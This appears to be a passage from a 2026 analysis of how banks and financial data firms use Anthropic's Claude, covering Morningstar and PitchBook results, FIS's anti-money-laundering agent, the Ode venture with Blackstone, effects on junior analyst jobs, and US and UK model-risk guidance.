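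PitchBook's growth in the third quarter came mainly from direct data, which clients load into their own systems, while growth in its main software product slowed. This would happen if clients still wanted the data but had less use for the software around it. Diefendorf said in May that clients who bought direct data also tended to buy more seats, but by autumn that effect was too weak to maintain the main product's earlier growth rate.

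PitchBook's adjusted operating profit fell 1.1% in the third quarter, partly because of severance pay, sales commissions and spending on AI. Morningstar's overall adjusted operating profit rose 26%, as did its reported net profit. Earnings per share rose more, by 41%, because the company had bought back many of its own shares.

The buybacks also give a rough record of the share price. Morningstar paid an average of $240.17 a share in 2025, before the worst of the fear about AI. From January to March 2026 it spent $300 million at an average of about $174 a share (Morningstar, 2026). The shares fell more than 3% during trading on 5 May and closed at $166.56. Morningstar paid an average of about $176 from April to June and about $206 from July to September, which was 23% above the 5 May close.

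Higher profits explain much of this recovery. Morningstar's earnings per share, totaled over the previous four quarters, rose 17%, from $9.78 in March to $11.40 in September. FactSet's shares, by contrast, rose while its reported earnings fell.

In mid-August Sure Dividend (2026) put Morningstar's market value at about $7.7 billion, or roughly $204 a share. On 27 October, the day before the third-quarter results, finanzen.at's *Ausblick* (2026) listed the shares at 200.30 without giving a currency. If the price was in dollars, the shares had gained about 20% since 5 May but were still well below the average price Morningstar paid for its own shares in 2025.

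## What banks and other financial firms do with the agents

Revenue at all four data companies was still growing in autumn 2026. One possible reason is that much of the work their clients have given Claude, such as coding, email and compliance, needs little purchased data. The best-documented case is an agent for investigating money laundering, which works mainly from a bank's own records.

### FIS's agent for money-laundering cases

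Fidelity National Information Services, or FIS, keeps the central records of accounts and payments for thousands of financial institutions. On 4 May 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its ten templates, FIS announced that it was building a Financial Crimes AI Agent with help from Anthropic's engineers. The agent is separate from the templates. FIS owns it and runs it in a private cloud, using Claude models.

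American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when, for example, transactions of $5,000 or more may involve money laundering. They must also report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals often split deposits to stay below that amount. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, describes the process from first alert to final report.

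Suppose a garden centre pays in $9,400, $9,700, $9,200 and $9,600 in cash within eight days in April. With FIS's agent, the case might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software flags four deposits just under $10,000 | The bank's existing monitoring system |
| First review (Level 1) | Spring sales explain the $37,900 total, but last April the owner paid in about $19,000 at a time | The agent gathers the history and recommends a next step; an analyst closes the case or passes it on |
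| Investigation (Level 2) | Most of the money went to an unrelated company within two days | The agent collects the records and compares them with known laundering patterns; an investigator judges them |
| Decision | The bank decides whether to report the customer | The investigator |
| Report | The bank describes what happened and why it is suspicious | The agent drafts; staff check and file |
| Follow-up | The bank watches the account and reports again if the activity continues | The bank |

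The agent does most of the searching and drafting. Amalgamated Bank (2026), one of two banks in the pilot, says its investigators keep full authority over decisions, including whether to file a report. The agent can't close a case without an analyst's confirmation, and it links each statement to a source record.

FIS put the agent on sale to all American banks on 15 October, when Amalgamated was still installing it (FIS, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention BMO, the other pilot bank. It says the agent should cut the time spent on first reviews by more than 90%, on deeper investigations by about 98% and on writing reports by more than 80%. Amalgamated calculated these savings by comparing its current process with the agent's expected abilities. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) points out that they are projections. No measured results appear to have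 followed.

The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the role FIS describes for people. FIS cites research showing that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. In a ten-hour case, an agent that assembled all the data would save four to six hours. A 98% saving would leave the investigator 12 minutes to read the evidence, check it and decide, so the agent would have to do nearly all of the analysis as well.

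A bank also needs to know how many criminals the agent misses. FIS cites an estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false alarms. An agent that recommended closing every case would therefore be right at least 90% of the time but catch nobody. In May FIS said it would evaluate the agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. All three could improve even if the agent missed more real cases.

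FIS cut its 2026 forecast on 4 November, and its shares fell about 15% before the market opened, according to dpa-AFX's *FIS Slashes FY26 Outlook; CFO James Kehoe To Step Down* (2026). The agent had been on sale for less than three weeks, so the cut is weak evidence about demand for it.

The agent probably brings little business to the four data companies, since most of the evidence is in account and payment records that banks or FIS already hold. FIS plans more agents for credit decisions, fraud prevention, keeping deposits and taking on new customers. The agent for new customers might use Moody's records.

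### What other firms say they use Claude for

Most of what banks, insurers and funds have said publicly about Claude comes from testimonials that Anthropic selected for its May announcement. More evidence has since come from PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work*, which described several uses in November, and Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which drew on people inside the banks.

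| Firm | Use of Claude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlyle, a private equity firm | Investing, operations and portfolio management | Testimonial |
| Walleye Capital, a hedge fund | All staff, about 400 people, use Claude Code | Testimonial with a count of users |
| An unnamed customer, apparently an insurer | Assistants for its engineers | Testimonial |
| BNY | Operational work | Press report, and apparently a testimonial too |
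| Citadel | Financial modelling | Press report, no measured result |
| Barclays | Processing about 120,000 client emails a day | Press report with a count of use |
| Amalgamated Bank | Money-laundering investigations | The bank's projection |
| Some of the largest American banks | Finding security flaws | Independent reporting from several sources |

None of these firms says it uses one of the ten templates, but some of their work is similar. One testimonial describes analysts using Claude in Excel to build and update models of the companies they follow, which is what the model builder template is for.

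The Barclays figure shows that a large bank uses Claude heavily, but not how much work Claude saves. If sorting each email used to take someone a minute, 120,000 emails would be a day's work for 250 people. But the bank may already have had software that did most of the sorting, and staff may still have to check Claude's work.

Reuters has the strongest independent evidence, though it concerns computer security. Banks using Claude Mythos found hundreds to thousands of low- to moderate-risk flaws in their systems. They fixed some within days that they might previously have left for weeks. Smaller banks had trouble affording the model, which cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, and lacked the computing power to use it.

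Anthropic's customer figures also show wide adoption. In May, financial institutions made up about 40% of its 50 largest customers, according to CNA's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption*. By November, its customers included the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, and about 250 customers across all industries had each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic in a year. These figures measure spending, which may far exceed what the firms save.

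The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies in various industries, and 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A consultant also told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Even so, 85% of financial firms plan to spend more on AI, according to PYMNTS.

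### Slow adoption and the venture with Blackstone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told bankers in New York on 5 May that the company's revenue was held back by how fast use of its models spreads, "not by the power of the models", ThePrint reported. He was claiming that businesses could already get much more from the models than they were paying for. At the same event, he said first-quarter revenue had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis, which means it roughly tripled in three months.

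FIS's agent partly supports this. It took more than five months to go from announcement to general sale, even with Anthropic's engineers on the team, and its first bank was still installing it at that point. Someone has to connect a bank's systems, write down its procedures and set permissions before a model can do useful work there. But the models' errors also slow adoption. If an agent made almost no mistakes in valuations or ledgers, banks would need to check its work less and could hand over work sooner. Amodei also had a commercial reason to blame slow adoption, because that explanation gives investors reason to expect revenue as customers catch up.

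The day before that event, Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman had announced a company to speed up adoption. In their joint release, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, called the shortage of skilled people to install AI one of the main bottlenecks.

The venture is worth $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are each investing about $300 million, and Goldman is investing $150 million, according to *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). The remaining $450 million or so presumably comes from the other backers, which include Apollo and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC.

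The new company serves mid-sized businesses, including community banks, that can't build such systems themselves. In a typical project, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), a small team works with the customer to find where Claude would help most, then builds a system around the customer's existing work and maintains it. The largest banks get similar help from consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC.

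Many of the venture's first customers will be companies that its investors own. If Blackstone owns a manufacturer that hires the venture, it can gain from both the manufacturer's savings and the venture's fees. This incentive should bring in customers quickly, but their contracts will be weak evidence of demand, because an owner with a stake in the supplier may have encouraged them to sign. Goldman's praise for Claude deserves similar caution, since the bank is an Anthropic customer and an investor in the venture.

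In July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic. It uses Claude where it can and rivals' models where it can't (Dina, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, 2026). In August it made its first acquisition, a consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). Anthropic is also backing a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) says it should open by the end of the year, with hubs in London and Berlin.

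### Competition for the same budgets

OpenAI also has its own venture for installing AI in businesses and, since September, has offered a version of ChatGPT for bankers. By early 2026 Anthropic received 40% of American companies' spending on AI, while OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%, according to Quartz.

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for banks' technology budgets with firms that sell finished tools for finance. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) names the start-ups Rogo and Hebbia, which automate research and document work, and two content owners, Bloomberg and AlphaSense. Bloomberg sells market data and news through its terminal, and AlphaSense sells a search service for company documents and research.

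PYMNTS argues that data owners such as LSEG, Daloopa and PitchBook can earn money whichever AI product succeeds, because they supply both the large AI companies and the start-ups. This is true of their data but not their software. If a bank buys Rogo and gives it access to FactSet's figures, FactSet still earns from the data, but the bank has less reason to pay for FactSet's own agents. A bank with a fixed budget may also cut its data spending to pay for the new tool. The 85% of financial firms that plan to spend more on AI may not plan to spend more overall.

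Banks have some bargaining power. AI companies want banks' specialist knowledge to improve their models, but banks fear that sharing it could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). FIS tries to reassure banks by keeping clients' data within systems it controls and by keeping each bank's rules and procedures separate. This gives FIS an advantage over start-ups that banks don't yet trust with their records.

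### Junior jobs and data seats

Several of the ten agents do work that banks usually give to junior analysts, such as building comparables and preparing slides. At the May event, Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, said technology would improve people's lives but called its harmful effects "a legitimate concern", according to CNA. The firms' statements about Claude described above include no figures for jobs cut or junior staff hired. FIS and Amalgamated say they want investigators to spend the time saved on harder cases.

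Any effect on hiring would take time to appear. Large investment banks fill many analyst jobs from the previous summer's interns, so they had already chosen much of the 2026 intake by May. Suppose a bank hires 50 analysts a year for a two-year programme, then cuts its intake to 30. Its total would fall from 100 analysts to 80 after one year and 60 after two. Even if the bank decided on the cut the day after Anthropic's launch, most of the fall would come in 2027 and 2028.

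A bank that saves analysts' time needn't cut staff by the same proportion. If agents save 40% of the time on tasks that fill half an analyst's week, they free a fifth of the week. A bank with 100 analysts could then do the same work with 80, or keep all 100 and do 25% more. It might keep them all if more pitches brought in more deals. It also needs people who can spot a bad comparable, and most of them learned that as junior analysts.

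The number of people who use financial data services is an indirect measure of analyst employment, because fewer analysts would need fewer seats. FactSet and PitchBook both had more users at their latest counts than a year earlier, which doesn't suggest that analysts are disappearing. But FactSet's count ends in the month of the launch, and both counts include many users who aren't junior bankers.

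The clearest measured job cuts are among FactSet's own technology staff, which the company linked to coding agents. Finance may follow coding, as Anthropic predicts, but so far the evidence that junior bankers will lose jobs consists of forecasts and capable products.

### What supervisors require

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation or forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", in a passage quoted by American Banker. It still covers older kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

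Banks still have to control their agents. The guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, tells them to use their own risk management to decide what controls a tool needs if the guidance doesn't cover it. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but can act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI before deciding what to do next.

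The change leaves a gap for systems like FIS's. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But banks must still report suspicious customers. Examiners can review individual decisions, and they check that a bank has procedures for recording why it chose not to file a report, so the agent's log should be useful. The FFIEC also tells examiners that a bank shouldn't set the number of alerts just to suit its staffing. If investigations become cheaper, a bank may have to look into more alerts, which would use up some of the savings.

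A bank could test the agent by having a second investigator recheck a random tenth of closed cases. If the bank closes 900 cases a month on the agent's recommendation and nine are mistakes, the recheck would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one in the first month, and about 94% over three months. A bank that rechecked only cases the agent had marked as uncertain might never find the mistakes in the other cases.

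British supervisors rely on broader principles. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial safety, has applied model-risk principles to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. These banks must keep a list of their models, test them independently and monitor them in use, with no exception for AI. Under separate rules, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and named senior managers are accountable for their areas of the business. Staff who suspect money laundering tell the bank's reporting officer, who decides whether to notify the National Crime Agency.
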